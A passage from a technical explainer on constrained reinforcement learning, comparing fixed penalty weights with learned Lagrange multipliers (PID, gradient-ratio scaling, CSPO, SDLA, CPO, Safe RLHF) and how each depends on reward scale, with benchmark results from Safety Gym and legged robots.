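The first term responds to the current excess. In the second, I is the running total of past excesses, which the algorithm keeps from going negative. The third, the derivative term, responds when the cost rises above its earlier value, C_prev, even if the cost is still within the budget. It ignores falling costs, so it never slows a recovery. The constants K_P, K_I and K_D are the gains, and setting K_P and K_D to zero restores the standard update.

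Suppose the budget is 25, the cost has just risen from 31 to 35, and the running total is 200. With gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.01, the three terms are 1, 2 and 0.04, so λ is 3.04. If the cost then dropped to 25, the first and third terms would fall to zero and λ would be 2, while the standard update would still apply the full accumulated penalty.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on four Safety Gym tasks. Adding a proportional term reduced the total excess cost over training for all values of K_I below 0.1. Raising K_I also suppressed the oscillations but lowered returns. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, the penalty swung between extremes from one update to the next when K_I was 0.1, much as the delivery robot alternates between A and C when its rewards are too small.

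With integral control alone and λ starting at zero, increasing the multiplier's step size K_I tenfold has nearly the same effect as dividing the rewards by ten. Testing a range of step sizes therefore approximately tests a range of reward scales too.

Stooke and colleagues make the general argument by comparing two constrained problems that are identical except that the rewards in one are multiplied by ρ. Since λ* is ρ times as large in the scaled problem, the designer must multiply the initial multiplier and all three gains by ρ for learning to follow the same path. PID control damps oscillation, but it still depends on reward scale and adds two gains that need rescaling.

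They tested this on a task where a simple robot moves to a series of goals among hazards, with a cost limit of 25. They multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10, and kept K_P at 0.1 and K_I at 0.001 without a derivative term. The learning curves differed widely. With rewards multiplied by 10, training went as if the gains had been divided by 10, and λ had still not reached its final level when the run ended.

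Further runs used integral control alone and scaled the gain, K_I, with the rewards. The learning dynamics were the same with a K_I of 0.001 and rewards multiplied by 0.1, a K_I of 0.01 and the original rewards, and a K_I of 0.1 and rewards multiplied by 10. This result directly confirms the correction rule, which most experiments on penalty weights can't do because they change the task and the units together.

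### Scaling the penalty by the ratio of gradients

A designer who doesn't know ρ can't apply that rule by hand. Stooke and colleagues let the software estimate the correction from two gradients. The reward gradient, ∇J, is the direction in which changing the network's parameters raises the return fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. The cost gradient, ∇C, is the same for cost. Their algorithm changes the policy in the direction

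(1 − u)∇J − uβ∇C,

where u = λ/(1 + λ) and β is the length of ∇J divided by the length of ∇C. At λ = 1, reward and cost therefore pull equally hard. The effective weight is λβ, and when rewards grow tenfold, β grows tenfold with them. The same λ then gives the same direction.

With this correction, the learning curves in the navigation task were nearly identical across the hundredfold range of reward scales. The correction also worked with integral control alone and in a harder task with the four-legged robot.

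At the solution, if the budget is binding and the policy can change smoothly, no small change can raise the return without raising the cost, so the gradients of return and cost point the same way. The ratio of their lengths is then the return gained per unit of cost, which is λ*. Because the algorithm measures this ratio as it trains, the learned λ only has to settle near 1. This makes 1 an obvious starting value, although Stooke and colleagues started from 0 in their experiments.

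But the same calculation holds at every point on a smooth return–cost frontier, so a λ of 1 keeps the policy wherever it already is. A λ above 1 moves the policy towards lower cost, and a λ below 1 moves it towards higher cost. The multiplier now controls how the cost changes rather than the cost itself. Integral control tends to oscillate in such a system, which makes the proportional term more useful.

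Gradient estimates can also be unreliable: if a batch of experience contains almost no harm, the measured cost gradient may be close to zero and β enormous. Stooke and colleagues reduce such jumps by averaging β over recent updates. They also tried a ratio based on how far each objective alone would move the policy, measured by KL divergence, which worked but gave less uniform curves. One possible reason is that KL divergence grows with the square of a small change. With plain gradient steps, multiplying the reward by ten would multiply that ratio by 100, which overcorrects.

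They suggest that running normalization of rewards and costs might have a similar effect. Dividing rewards by a standard deviation σ cancels ρ before λ enters the calculation, as group-normalized updates also do. σ still drifts during training, but a learned multiplier can follow the drift, so it does less damage here than it does to a fixed weight. If σ doubles, the effective weight doubles, the cost falls below the budget, and the algorithm lowers λ, though only as fast as its step size allows.

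### Caps, and dividing by 1 + λ

Many programs cap λ. OmniSafe's standard update has an optional upper bound, which is off by default, and its PID version has a maximum penalty. A cap is a sensible protection when no policy can meet the budget.

A cap on the multiplier is in points per collision, so it has to grow with the rewards. Once λ* exceeds the cap λ_max, the multiplier rises to the cap and stays there. The agent then maximizes ρJ − λ_max·C, which is equivalent to using a fixed penalty with an effective weight of λ_max/ρ. With a cap of 10, the delivery robot can't stay on route B once rewards have grown more than 20-fold. It takes the market route, has three collisions per delivery, and does not improve with further training.

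In a training log, a cap on λ that is too low looks the same as an impossible budget, because in both cases λ sits at its maximum while the cost stays too high. Raising the cap can help tell the two apart. If the cost then falls to the budget, the budget was achievable and the cap was too low.

Tessler and colleagues also keep λ between zero and a maximum, but show that the maximum can be infinite if the constraint holds at every policy where small changes can no longer reduce the cost. An agent trying only to reduce the cost could then never get stuck above the limit, so λ would not need a cap.

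Large multipliers also make the gradient large, which can destabilize the policy. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the whole objective by 1 + λ, and OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* shows the same division in its code. At λ = 3, reward gets a weight of 0.25 and cost gets 0.75. One unit of cost still offsets 3 points of reward, so the division doesn't change the best policy.

If rewards grow 100-fold and λ reaches 300, the update becomes 0.33∇J − 0.997∇C in terms of the original reward, which has the same direction as before and is about a third longer. Without the division, it would be 100 times as long. Dividing by 1 + λ therefore largely controls the size of the updates once λ has reached its new level.

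Dividing by 1 + λ does not help λ reach its required value. At the start, when λ is zero, the divisor is 1 and the update is still 100 times as large. The formula also adds 1, a pure number, to λ, which is measured in points per collision, so when the divisor starts to matter depends on the reward unit.

### Faster responses to a violation

More recent methods try to bring an agent back within its budget sooner. *CSPO*, the paper whose step size appears above, starts from the smallest change in the network's parameters that would remove the excess. If cost changed linearly, that change would be

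−(C − d)∇C / ‖∇C‖²,

where ‖∇C‖ is the length of the cost gradient. Where cost responds strongly to the parameters, a small change is enough, and a large one would overshoot. Where it responds weakly, the change has to be larger.

CSPO aims to remove a fraction α of the excess instead of all of it. While the cost is above the budget, it raises the multiplier to

λ + α(C − d)/‖∇C‖².

With an excess of 10 and α = 0.3, the added term is 0.12 if the cost gradient has a length of 5, but 12 if the length is 0.5. The term disappears once the cost is within the budget, so it doesn't change the solution of the constrained problem.

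In the point-robot navigation task, CSPO took an average of 3.1 rounds of training to return to the budget after a violation, compared with 7.1 for PPO-Lagrangian, which uses the standard update. For a running robot with a speed limit, the averages were 8.2 and 26.3. A method with an ordinary squared penalty averaged 3.2 rounds on the running task.

Belouadah and colleagues also tested four values each of the initial multiplier and the step size. With CSPO, initial multipliers from 0.001 to 0.05 led to similar returns and costs, while 0.1 made the agent persistently too cautious. The step size mostly affected early training. PPO-Lagrangian was more sensitive to both settings. High initial multipliers often made it too cautious, low ones could lead to long periods of constraint violation, and some step sizes caused larger oscillations.

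That robustness is useful, but it isn't invariance to reward scale. Starting values of λ from 0.001 to 0.05 are all practically zero, because a single plain update with η = 0.035 and an excess of 10 moves λ by 0.35. The lasting effect of starting at 0.1 is harder to explain, since one plain update would remove it if the cost were 3 below the budget. The agent may have learned cautious behavior early, or an optimizer such as Adam may have changed λ in smaller steps.

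If all costs and the budget are multiplied by κ, the added term's correction to the parameters stays the same, because (C − d)∇C and ‖∇C‖² both grow by κ². The correction does not scale with the reward, however, so multiplying rewards by 100 makes it a hundredth as strong relative to the reward gradient.

The theory in *CSPO* has the same dependence. It guarantees that a small update reduces the violation once the excess is larger than roughly δ/α, where δ is a bound on the reward gradient times a bound on the cost gradient. If rewards are 100 times as large, the excess must also be 100 times as large before the guarantee applies. The designer can't offset this by raising α 100-fold, because α can't exceed 1. The experiments set α to 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for robots with speed limits.

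Another way to damp the oscillations is active disturbance rejection control, a technique from control engineering that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*. The method treats the multiplier as a force acting on the cost, and groups everything else that changes the cost, such as noise or the agent learning new skills, into one unknown disturbance. An observer, a small formula that runs alongside training, estimates this disturbance from recent costs so that the multiplier can counteract it.

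The method also tightens the limit gradually. Suppose the cost starts at 75 and isn't changing, the budget is 25, and the tightening speed is 0.1. The temporary limit is then about 62 after 10 updates and 27 after 50. The multiplier responds to the distance from this moving limit, so it doesn't rise sharply at the start of training. The method allows some early violations of the budget to get smoother control.

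With PPO in a task where a simulated racing car drives to goals, the cost exceeded the budget in 81% of training with the standard update, 72% with PID and 47% with the new method. In further runs of the same task that varied one gain between 0.01 and 1, the violation rate rose from 20% to 33% and then 70%, compared with 79% for PID. Zhang and colleagues call the method robust because every setting beat PID, but the designer still has to tune the gain because the violation rate more than triples over that range.

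The observer's gain determines how quickly it reacts, and the software automatically computes a lower bound for it from changes in the measured cost. This helps the observer keep up with costs that change quickly, but it doesn't correct for the reward scale. The underlying model assumes that raising λ by 1 always has the same effect on how the cost changes. If rewards grow 100-fold, though, the same increase has only about a hundredth of its former effect on the agent's choices. Changes in the cost may reflect this indirectly, but no term in the update measures it.

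Apart from the moving limit, the new update is a PID rule whose gains come from three numbers, so the argument about multiplying every gain by ρ still applies. The experiments also capped the multiplier at 100. The method reduces oscillation and delay, but a designer who rescales the rewards would still have to rescale λ.

### Multipliers without a step size

If the step size causes the problem, an algorithm could instead solve for λ afresh at each update. The obvious method, choosing the best response to the current policy, fails because it pushes λ to an extreme. The best response is the largest λ allowed if the cost is even slightly above the limit, and zero if it is below. With a cost limit of 25 and a cap of 10 on λ, λ would jump from 0 to 10 as the cost went from 24.9 to 25.1.

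Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace this jump with a smooth response. Their method, SDLA, chooses the λ between 0 and a cap that minimizes

τ log E[exp((R − λC)/τ)] + λ(d − C̄) + λ²/(2β).

Here R and C are the return and cost of a single episode, E is the average over recent episodes, and C̄ is the average cost. The numbers τ and β are fixed settings, and this β is unrelated to the ratio of gradients. A search of 15 steps finds the minimum. Between the two limits, the answer satisfies

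λ = β(C̄ + m − d),

where m is another average of cost, which gives more weight to episodes with a high penalized return.

If all episodes have the same cost, m equals C̄, and the penalty starts when the cost reaches half the budget, which helps to prevent violations. In a task where a four-legged robot walks under a speed limit, the cost exceeded the budget in 6.7% of logged updates, compared with 38.7% for PPO-Lagrangian. In the games built on *Doom*, SDLA kept the average cost within the budget in all 18 combinations of game and difficulty, using the same τ and β throughout. Returns in those games ranged from about 3 to 243, so the same settings can tolerate some variation in reward scale in practice.

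SDLA depends on the reward scale more than the standard update does, because it keeps no running total of how far the cost exceeds the budget. The standard multiplier keeps rising until the cost meets the budget. With SDLA, a constant excess produces a constant λ, so the cost can settle above the budget.

This example uses the experiments' β of 0.1 and a budget of 25, and assumes that the frontier has a constant slope of 0.8 points per unit of cost and that all episodes have the same cost. λ then reaches 0.8 at a cost of 16.5, which is within the budget. If rewards grow tenfold, λ must reach 8, which happens only at a cost of 52.5, and more training wouldn't lower that cost. If rewards are 100 times as large, λ would have to reach 80, but the experiments cap it at 10.

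τ also makes SDLA sensitive to the reward unit. With τ = 1, as in the experiments, an episode that scores 10 points more than another of equal cost gets about 22,000 times the weight in m. If rewards shrink 100-fold, the same episode gets only 1.1 times the weight. To keep SDLA's policy unchanged when rewards are multiplied by ρ, a designer has to multiply τ, β and the cap by ρ as well, which scales the whole expression by ρ.

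Yu and colleagues prove that SDLA finds the constrained optimum if β equals λ* divided by m at the solution and some other conditions hold. A designer would need to know λ* to choose that β. Yu and colleagues also tested values of β from 0.1 upwards, including infinity, and the final average cost stayed below 25 in every case. A larger β strengthens the penalty, as smaller rewards would, so these tests don't establish what happens in the more dangerous case, when rewards grow.

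Constrained policy optimization, or CPO, also calculates a new multiplier at every step, but its calculation includes the reward gradient. Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced it in 2017. As *CSPO* sets out the method, each update looks for the change Δ in the network's parameters that maximizes

g·Δ subject to C − d + a·Δ ≤ 0 and Δ·HΔ ≤ δ.

The vectors g and a are the gradients of return and cost. The first condition requires the predicted cost after the update to be within the budget. The second limits how much the policy may change, with the matrix H measuring how strongly each change in the parameters affects the agent's behaviour. When both conditions can hold and both are binding, the solution is

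Δ = H⁻¹(g − νa)/μ,

where ν is the multiplier for the budget and μ the multiplier for the limit on change.

Multiplying the rewards by ρ multiplies g by ρ. The two conditions don't involve the reward, so the best Δ stays the same. ν and μ also become ρ times as large, so ρ cancels in the formula. Since CPO computes both multipliers from scratch, there is no initial value to correct and no slow adjustment to a new level. If no permitted change would meet the budget, CPO ignores the reward for that step and reduces the cost as fast as the limit on change allows.

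The label "reward agnostic" therefore fits CPO's update better than it fits RCPO, but it applies only to the update. CPO still relies on neural networks that predict future rewards and costs, and a large change of scale can slow their learning. This may have happened with the robot hand that Jain and colleagues trained.

An update that doesn't depend on the reward scale can still miss the cost limit for other reasons. CPO treats return and cost as linear over each step, works from noisy estimates, and keeps no running total to correct a persistent error. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, CPO's average cost was 33.3 against a limit of 25 on a task in which a simulated car presses buttons. PPO-Lagrangian, whose multiplier is slower and depends on the reward scale, averaged 25.8.

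## How much tuning penalties and budgets need

A fixed penalty requires the designer to choose only a weight, while a budget with a learned multiplier requires a limit, a starting value for the multiplier, one or more step sizes and often a cap. The table shows how each setting must change if rewards grow by a factor of ρ or costs by a factor of κ, and what a new task requires.

| Setting | Used with | Rewards × ρ | Costs × κ | New task |
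|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight λ | Fixed penalty | Multiply by ρ | Divide by κ | Search again to keep harm at a given level |
| Cost limit d | Budget | Keep | Multiply by κ | Keep, unless episodes change length, the acceptable harm changes or no policy can meet it |
| Initial multiplier | Budget | Multiply by ρ | Divide by κ | Check early training |
| Step size or PID gains | Budget | Multiply by ρ | Divide by κ² | Check for delay and oscillation |
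| Cap on the multiplier | Budget | Multiply by ρ | Divide by κ | Raise if λ* exceeds it |
| Normalization | Either | May cancel ρ | May cancel κ | Recheck the effective weight |

(The step-size row describes the standard update. If Adam adjusts the multiplier, the designer divides the step size by κ instead of κ².)

A designer can ignore any setting whose default works everywhere, so having more settings doesn't always mean more tuning. A fixed weight has no such default, and the search for one takes longer when the workable range is narrow. At its first site, the delivery robot took route B at any weight between 0.5 and 3. A sweep that multiplies the weight by six each time can't miss a range that wide. If the designer knows only that the right weight lies between 0.00001 and 100, such a sweep takes about ten runs. Tessler and colleagues jumped from 0.1 to 100, which could skip a much wider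 range than the robot's.

### Twenty-five multipliers on eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues also measured how much the best multiplier varies between the eight tasks whose frontiers they estimated. The tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. In four, a simple robot circles, reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box near hazards. In the other four, a legged robot runs or hops under a speed limit.

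They used their sweep of 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10 to estimate λ*, the multiplier at which the average cost should equal a given limit, and trained new agents with it. They compared these agents with agents whose multiplier was learned, either by the standard update or by a PID controller. They tested all three methods with two limits per task and ran every setting with ten random seeds. The total was 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

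| Task | Tighter limit | λ* | Looser limit | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | 1.07 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 25 | 2.31 |
| Button | 10 | 7.95 | 25 | 4.33 |
| Push | 10 | 2.24 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Hopper | 25 | 1.11 | 400 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | 25 | 1.19 | 400 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 1.70 | 400 | 0.79 |
| Ant | 25 | 1.28 | 400 | 0.61 |

At the same limit of 25, λ* ranged from 0.73 for Push to 4.33 for Button. Tightening the limit raised it on every task, roughly doubling it on most of them. (The 0.07 for Hopper is below the smallest multiplier in the sweep, so it probably comes from extending the curve.)

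These differences remained even though the software corrected for reward scale. It used the method of Stooke and colleagues, which multiplies λ by β, the ratio of the lengths of the reward and cost gradients. The correction seems to have accounted for most of the difference in units. Between the two fixed-multiplier results for each task, return rose by about 4 points per extra unit of cost on Walker2d and by about 0.25 on Push, yet λ* at a limit of 25 was 1.19 on Walker2d and 0.73 on Push. Spoor and colleagues attribute the steeper frontiers of the speed-limited tasks to the different scales of return and cost.

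The remaining variation is harder to explain, because in theory the correction brings λ* close to 1 on every task. Noise may explain part of it. Random errors make a measured gradient longer on average, so a noisy cost gradient makes β too small, and λ has to be larger to compensate. The correction also makes the effective weight λβ change throughout training, so a "fixed" multiplier here doesn't fix an exchange rate. The slopes suggest that the best weights would have differed far more without the correction.

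The next table gives return, then cost, for some of the 16 combinations of task and cost limit. Bold marks the highest return among the methods whose average cost was within the limit.

| Task and limit | Fixed λ* | Standard update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, 25 | 45.2; 4.8 | 41.8; 19.9 | **46.1; 23.4** |
| Goal, 10 | 5.8; 8.5 | **6.6; 9.1** | 22.3; 27.5 |
| Goal, 25 | 23.8; 25.5 | 22.8; 25.5 | 24.7; 30.8 |
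| Push, 10 | 0.9; 11.9 | **0.6; 8.9** | 2.0; 10.7 |
| Push, 25 | 5.0; 28.1 | 4.4; 25.4 | **5.5; 20.4** |
| Walker2d, 25 | 2,669; 3.0 | **3,128; 22.6** | 3,132; 29.8 |
| HalfCheetah, 400 | **4,089; 283.8** | 2,940; 315.4 | 3,366; 387.0 |
| Ant, 25 | −2,602; 0.5 | 3,387; 27.8 | **3,332; 18.6** |
| Ant, 400 | 4,023; 506.3 | **2,727; 323.5** | 2,204; 376.7 |

Even with the multiplier fixed at λ*, a value chosen from 250 earlier runs, agents often missed the cost limit. Their average cost exceeded the limit in 7 of the 16 cases, and in several others it fell so far below that they gave up return unnecessarily. It came within 20% of the limit in only 7 cases, compared with 13 for the standard update and 10 for PID. Spoor and colleagues attribute some of these misses to the smoothing of the curves from which they read λ*.

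The learned multipliers weren't reliable either. The standard update exceeded the limit in 4 cases, usually by a little, and PID exceeded it in 7. Among methods within the limit, the standard update had the highest return in 7 cases, PID in 6 and fixed λ* in 2. All three exceeded the limit in the Goal task with a limit of 25. Many of these differences in return are small compared with the variation between runs. For HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier's average cost of 284 has a standard deviation of 428, so at least one run must have gone far over the limit.

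PID may have done badly because of its gains. Spoor and colleagues tested only one set, with K_P and K_I both at 0.0001 and no derivative term, and say a broader search would be informative. In the Goal task with a limit of 10, the PID agents finished about 17 above the limit. At that excess, the integral term adds about 0.0017 to the multiplier per update, or about 3 over the 1,750 updates of a run. That would raise the multiplier from its starting value of 1 to about 4, which is below the λ* of 4.67.

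A run took about 23 core-hours, so sweeping 25 multipliers takes about 575 core-hours per task, even with only one seed each. A learned multiplier takes about 23 if its default settings work, but it needs a new run for each limit, whereas one sweep gives a multiplier for every limit on the curve.

Because the ranking of methods changed with the limit, Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at one limit where its frontier is steep and another where it is flatter. They suggest limits of 20 and 150 for Circle, 15 and 40 for Goal, 50 and 150 for Button, and 10 and 50 for Push. For the speed-limited robots, they suggest 5 and 400, plus 200 for Hopper.

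### A target for randomness

Spoor and colleagues also tried a different learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, on the Circle task. It produced a less favourable frontier, so changing the algorithm can require a new weight even when the task stays the same.

Soft Actor-Critic, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2018, is an early case of a constraint replacing a tuned weight. It adds an entropy bonus to the reward, weighted by a temperature α. The right α depends on the reward scale, so users of the first version had to tune that scale for each task. In a later version, the designer sets a minimum average entropy, and the algorithm adjusts α as a Lagrange multiplier.

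A target entropy needs little tuning because it has a widely used default, the negative of the number of action dimensions. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) used this default in their *Sauté RL* experiments. For a single action between −1 and 1, an entropy of −1 corresponds to a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

The entropy target doesn't depend on the reward, but it depends on the units of the actions. If the software measured the same action from −10 to 10 instead of −1 to 1, its entropy would rise by ln 10, or about 2.3. The old target would then let the agent's actions become a tenth as varied as before, relative to their range. Designers avoid this by scaling all actions to the same range. Safety limits have no equivalent convention, because no one can work out from a robot's design how many collisions are acceptable.

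### Seven walking robots

Some limits follow from a robot's design, such as the maximum speed of a motor. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, used such limits to train walking controllers for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, weighing between 11 and 135 kilograms. Earlier controllers had used 6 to 14 reward terms, each with a coefficient. Theirs used three, which rewarded the robot for following speed commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned the remaining requirements into 11 constraints, one of which let parts of the robot other than its feet touch the ground at most 2.5% of the time.

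The torque coefficient was the only reward coefficient that changed from robot to robot. It still varied thirtyfold, from 0.001 to 0.03, even though the software had already adjusted it for each robot's mass. This weight on energy use therefore transferred as badly as penalty weights usually do, and tuning took less work only because there were fewer weights.

Some limits also changed. The feet had to rise at least 5 centimetres on the two smallest robots, 7 on the other four-legged ones and 15 on the two-legged robot, which is as tall as a person. An engineer can choose these heights by looking at the robot. But Kim and colleagues set the limits on foot slip and unwanted body movement after checking training logs, so those also required trial runs.

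They also compared how well the two approaches transfer. They tuned a controller with 12 reward terms for one robot, Raibo, then trained one for another robot, Anymal C, with the same coefficients apart from the automatic correction for mass. Anymal C is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. It followed commands poorly and held its joints far from their normal positions, because the penalty for this was too small relative to the other rewards.

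With constraints, Anymal C's performance was closer to Raibo's, but not the same. In a version with a steeper reward for following commands, the average error was about half again as high on Anymal C (0.547) as on Raibo (0.367). Neither approach was retuned for the new robot, so the comparison is fair, though it covers only one pair of robots.

The training algorithm doesn't use a learned multiplier. It maximizes

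J + Σ log(d_k − C_k) / t,

where C_k is the cost for constraint k, d_k is its limit and t is a fixed setting. The logarithm falls steeply as a cost approaches its limit. Differentiating it shows that the effective weight on cost k is 1/[t(d_k − C_k)]. With t = 100, the weight is 1 when the cost is 0.01 below the limit and 10 when it is 0.001 below. If rewards grow tenfold, the ideal policy moves closer to the limit until the weight has also grown tenfold, but it doesn't cross the limit.

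Kim and colleagues used t = 100 for every robot. When they doubled the torque or smoothness coefficient, the controller still met every constraint. Changing t had more effect. At t = 1,000, body movement exceeded its limit, and at t = 10 the robot stayed so far inside its limits that it followed commands less well. Multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect on this formula as multiplying t by ten, so the choice of t would normally depend on reward scale. The software avoids this by standardizing the advantages computed from reward and cost before each update.

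Kim and colleagues used a small example to estimate the engineer's effort. They took a robot that could already move forward and trained it to stop hitting the ground with its body, stop slipping and adopt a trotting gait. With constraints, they added three limits one at a time, and each worked on the first attempt. With reward terms, they needed nine training runs to find the coefficients, trying 1, 100 and 10,000 for body contact, then 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000 for slipping, and then 100 and 10,000 for gait.

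The search took nine runs partly because of where it began. An engineer who started each coefficient at 10,000 would have needed about four. But that starting point would have come from experience with a similar robot, whereas an engineer who has never trained a robot can understand the slipping limit of 0.1 metres per second.

### Training on constraints alone

Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025), in *Constraints as Rewards*, used only constraints, with no separate reward, to train a robot with six telescopic legs to stand up from any position. They required each joint to finish within 0.001 radians or metres of its target and the robot not to fall over. A fuller version also limited the speed of the legs, the final tilt of the body and its contact with the floor. The algorithm gives every constraint its own multiplier and maximizes the weighted sum.

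The method uses no reward, so it has no reward scale to set. Only the ratios between the multipliers matter, apart from the effect of the bonus for randomness. During training, the multiplier for falling settled quickly, while those for the final pose kept rising.

The trained robot stood up in both simulation and reality, while controllers trained on five hand-designed rewards did not reach the upright pose. Ishihara and colleagues don't conclude that no reward would work. Their comparison also doesn't test weights, because the five rewards differ mainly in the formula that scores the pose. Only one has an explicit coefficient on that formula, and they report a single value for it.

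Even with learned weights, the designer still has to choose the algorithm, the multiplier's step size and how often it updates. PPO-Lagrangian failed with the same constraints, while two algorithms derived from Soft Actor-Critic succeeded. The step size was 0.1 and updates came every 5,000 iterations, which allows about 200 updates in a run of a million iterations. Adam changes a multiplier by roughly the step size at each update, so no multiplier could rise much above 20.

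The balance did not satisfy every constraint either. The limit on contact between the body and the floor was zero, but the final controller had a contact rate of 0.6%, slightly more than the 0.5% of a controller trained without that limit. The approach also can't express a goal such as walking as fast as possible. Ishihara and colleagues suggest combining constraints with a reward for such goals.

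### Helpful and harmless language models

Designers of language models often have no physical unit for harm and no obvious limit to set on it. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge the helpfulness and harmfulness of answers separately. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmfulness judgments, then used both to train Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model. A learned multiplier held the average cost score below a limit.

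They compared this with fixed penalties at seven weights from 0.01 to 100. At extreme weights, the model improved on one objective at the expense of the other. Moderate weights improved both, but by less than the learned multiplier did. The seven weights cover four orders of magnitude, so a range as narrow as the delivery robot's could fall between two of them. The comparison therefore favours learned weights over a coarse search, but a finer search might have narrowed the difference.

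The cost model makes the limit partly interpretable. People also labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, and training pushed the scores of safe answers below zero and those of unsafe answers above zero. The score is the logarithm of the predicted odds that an answer is unsafe, so a score of −2 corresponds to a 12% probability and a score of 0 to 50%.

But an average of these scores doesn't determine the share of unsafe answers. If nine answers score −2 and one scores 10, the average is −0.8, which meets a limit of zero even though the tenth answer is almost certainly harmful. Dai and colleagues can make the limit stricter with a setting d, which they describe as controlling the probability of harmful answers. A designer would still have to measure that probability for each value of d, much as they would measure collisions for each penalty weight.

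*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues the opposite, that a learned multiplier is harder to tune than a fixed penalty because the right value can differ from prompt to prompt. It also notes that the learned multiplier's guarantees hold only on average. The paper instead proposes a fixed penalty that applies only to answers over the safety limit. If the penalty weight is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, the violation is at most ε.

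That bound depends on the reward scale. With a largest reward of 10 and an ε of 0.1, the weight must be at least 100, and if rewards grow tenfold, it must be at least 1,000. Instead of the weight in the bound, the experiments use a fixed, moderate one, which is easier to train with, but the designer must then test whether it is large enough.

### A limit of 25, and a limit of zero

Researchers can also reuse budgets by default without reconsidering them. In Safety Gym and its successor, they commonly allow a cost of 25 per episode. Stooke and colleagues, Belouadah and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues all used that limit. Sharing a limit makes results comparable, but the same limit can be strict in one task and lenient in another, and none of the limits that Spoor and colleagues recommend is 25.

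In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tightened the limit to zero for tasks in which a robot had to push a box to a goal without entering hazardous areas. The table shows the success rate and average cost for two methods with learned multipliers, PPO-Lagrangian and the related TRPO-Lagrangian, and for their proposed method.

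| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassPush1 | 1%; 1.41 | 5%; 0.00 | 55%; 0.00 |
| PointPush1 | 0%; 8.34 | 8%; 1.39 | 84%; 0.00 |
| CarPush1 | 2%; 2.28 | 11%; 3.64 | 88%; 0.00 |
| AntPush1 | 0%; 0.00 | 0%; 0.00 | 79%; 0.48 |
| PointPush2 | 3%; 4.81 | 2%; 4.73 | 57%; 0.00 |
| CarPush2 | 1%; 54.02 | 0%; 7.28 | 58%; 0.25 |

The methods with learned multipliers almost never succeeded, and in most tasks they didn't reach zero cost either. Yang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. The standard multiplier update is also a problem when the cost limit is zero. Costs can't be negative, so the excess C − d can't be either, and the update can raise the multiplier but never lower it. An accident early in training therefore raises the penalty permanently, even after the agent has learned to avoid such accidents.

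The tasks could be solved, since the proposed method usually succeeded with almost no safety cost. But it had advantages, because a planner with estimates of the obstacles' positions worked out safe paths and the learning algorithm only chose where to send the robot next. In tests with a real robot arm, the proposed method succeeded in 8 of 10 attempts and TRPO-Lagrangian in none, both without violations.

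Yang and colleagues didn't run the older methods at a limit of 25, but Spoor and colleagues' Push task offers a partial comparison. With the standard update, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 cut the return from 4.4 to 0.6. On the Circle task, the same change made almost no difference. So a designer who changes only d may still have to retune the algorithm, depending on the task.

Yang and colleagues trained the older methods, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, for 60 million steps on five of the six tasks, compared with about 10 million for their own method. They used the original code for the older methods and report no new search for multiplier settings at the stricter limit. A smaller step size for the multiplier, a cap on it, or a gradual lowering of the limit might have helped.

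### Unequal tuning

Any comparison of this kind depends on how much tuning each method received. Sootla and colleagues describe their tuning in enough detail to quantify it. In their method, Sauté, the agent can see how much of its cost budget remains, and a fixed penalty replaces its reward once the budget is gone. Sauté is designed to keep every episode within the budget, which is stricter than limiting the average cost. The table shows which method they tuned in each environment and how many combinations their lists of settings allow.

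| Environment | Method tuned | Possible combinations | Methods left on defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | None | – | All |
| Double pendulum | TRPO-Lagrangian | 81 | Sauté, CPO |
| Reacher (robot arm) | TRPO-Lagrangian | 81 | Sauté, CPO |
| Safety Gym | Sauté | 108 | TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO |

On the double pendulum, the search found no settings much better than TRPO-Lagrangian's defaults, which suggests that its settings weren't the problem there. In Safety Gym, only the new method was tuned, so its advantage there is less convincing.

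Sootla and colleagues also tried a PID controller and found no significant improvement over TRPO-Lagrangian "even after significant tuning efforts". They don't list the gains they tried, but all their reported results use a K_P of 0.1 and a K_I of 0.01. That K_P is 1,000 times the value Spoor and colleagues used, and the K_I is 100 times theirs.

In two of the three environments in this comparison, better gains could hardly have helped, because a multiplier of zero already met the budget on average. The Safety Gym budget was 20, and an agent trained with no safety term had an average cost of 16.2 with one robot and 19.9 with the other. The unconstrained agent exceeded the budget only in Reacher, where its average cost was 18.2 against a limit of 10. There, PID reduced the average to 5.7 and the standard update reduced it to 6.4, with similar task performance, but neither had converged.

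The fixed penalty in Sauté needed little tuning. On the double pendulum, with a budget of 40, Sootla and colleagues tried penalties from 0 to 100,000, and the average cost stayed between 37.6 and 38.4. The largest penalties produced a few more bad episodes, perhaps for numerical reasons. Like Wolf and colleagues' squared penalty, the fixed penalty doesn't discourage harm within the budget.

Sauté also lets the designer change the budget after training, which neither an ordinary penalty nor a learned multiplier allows. An agent trained with a budget of 60 did about as well at 40 and 80 as agents trained for those budgets. Training with random budgets between 5 and 100 further reduced the number of bad episodes.

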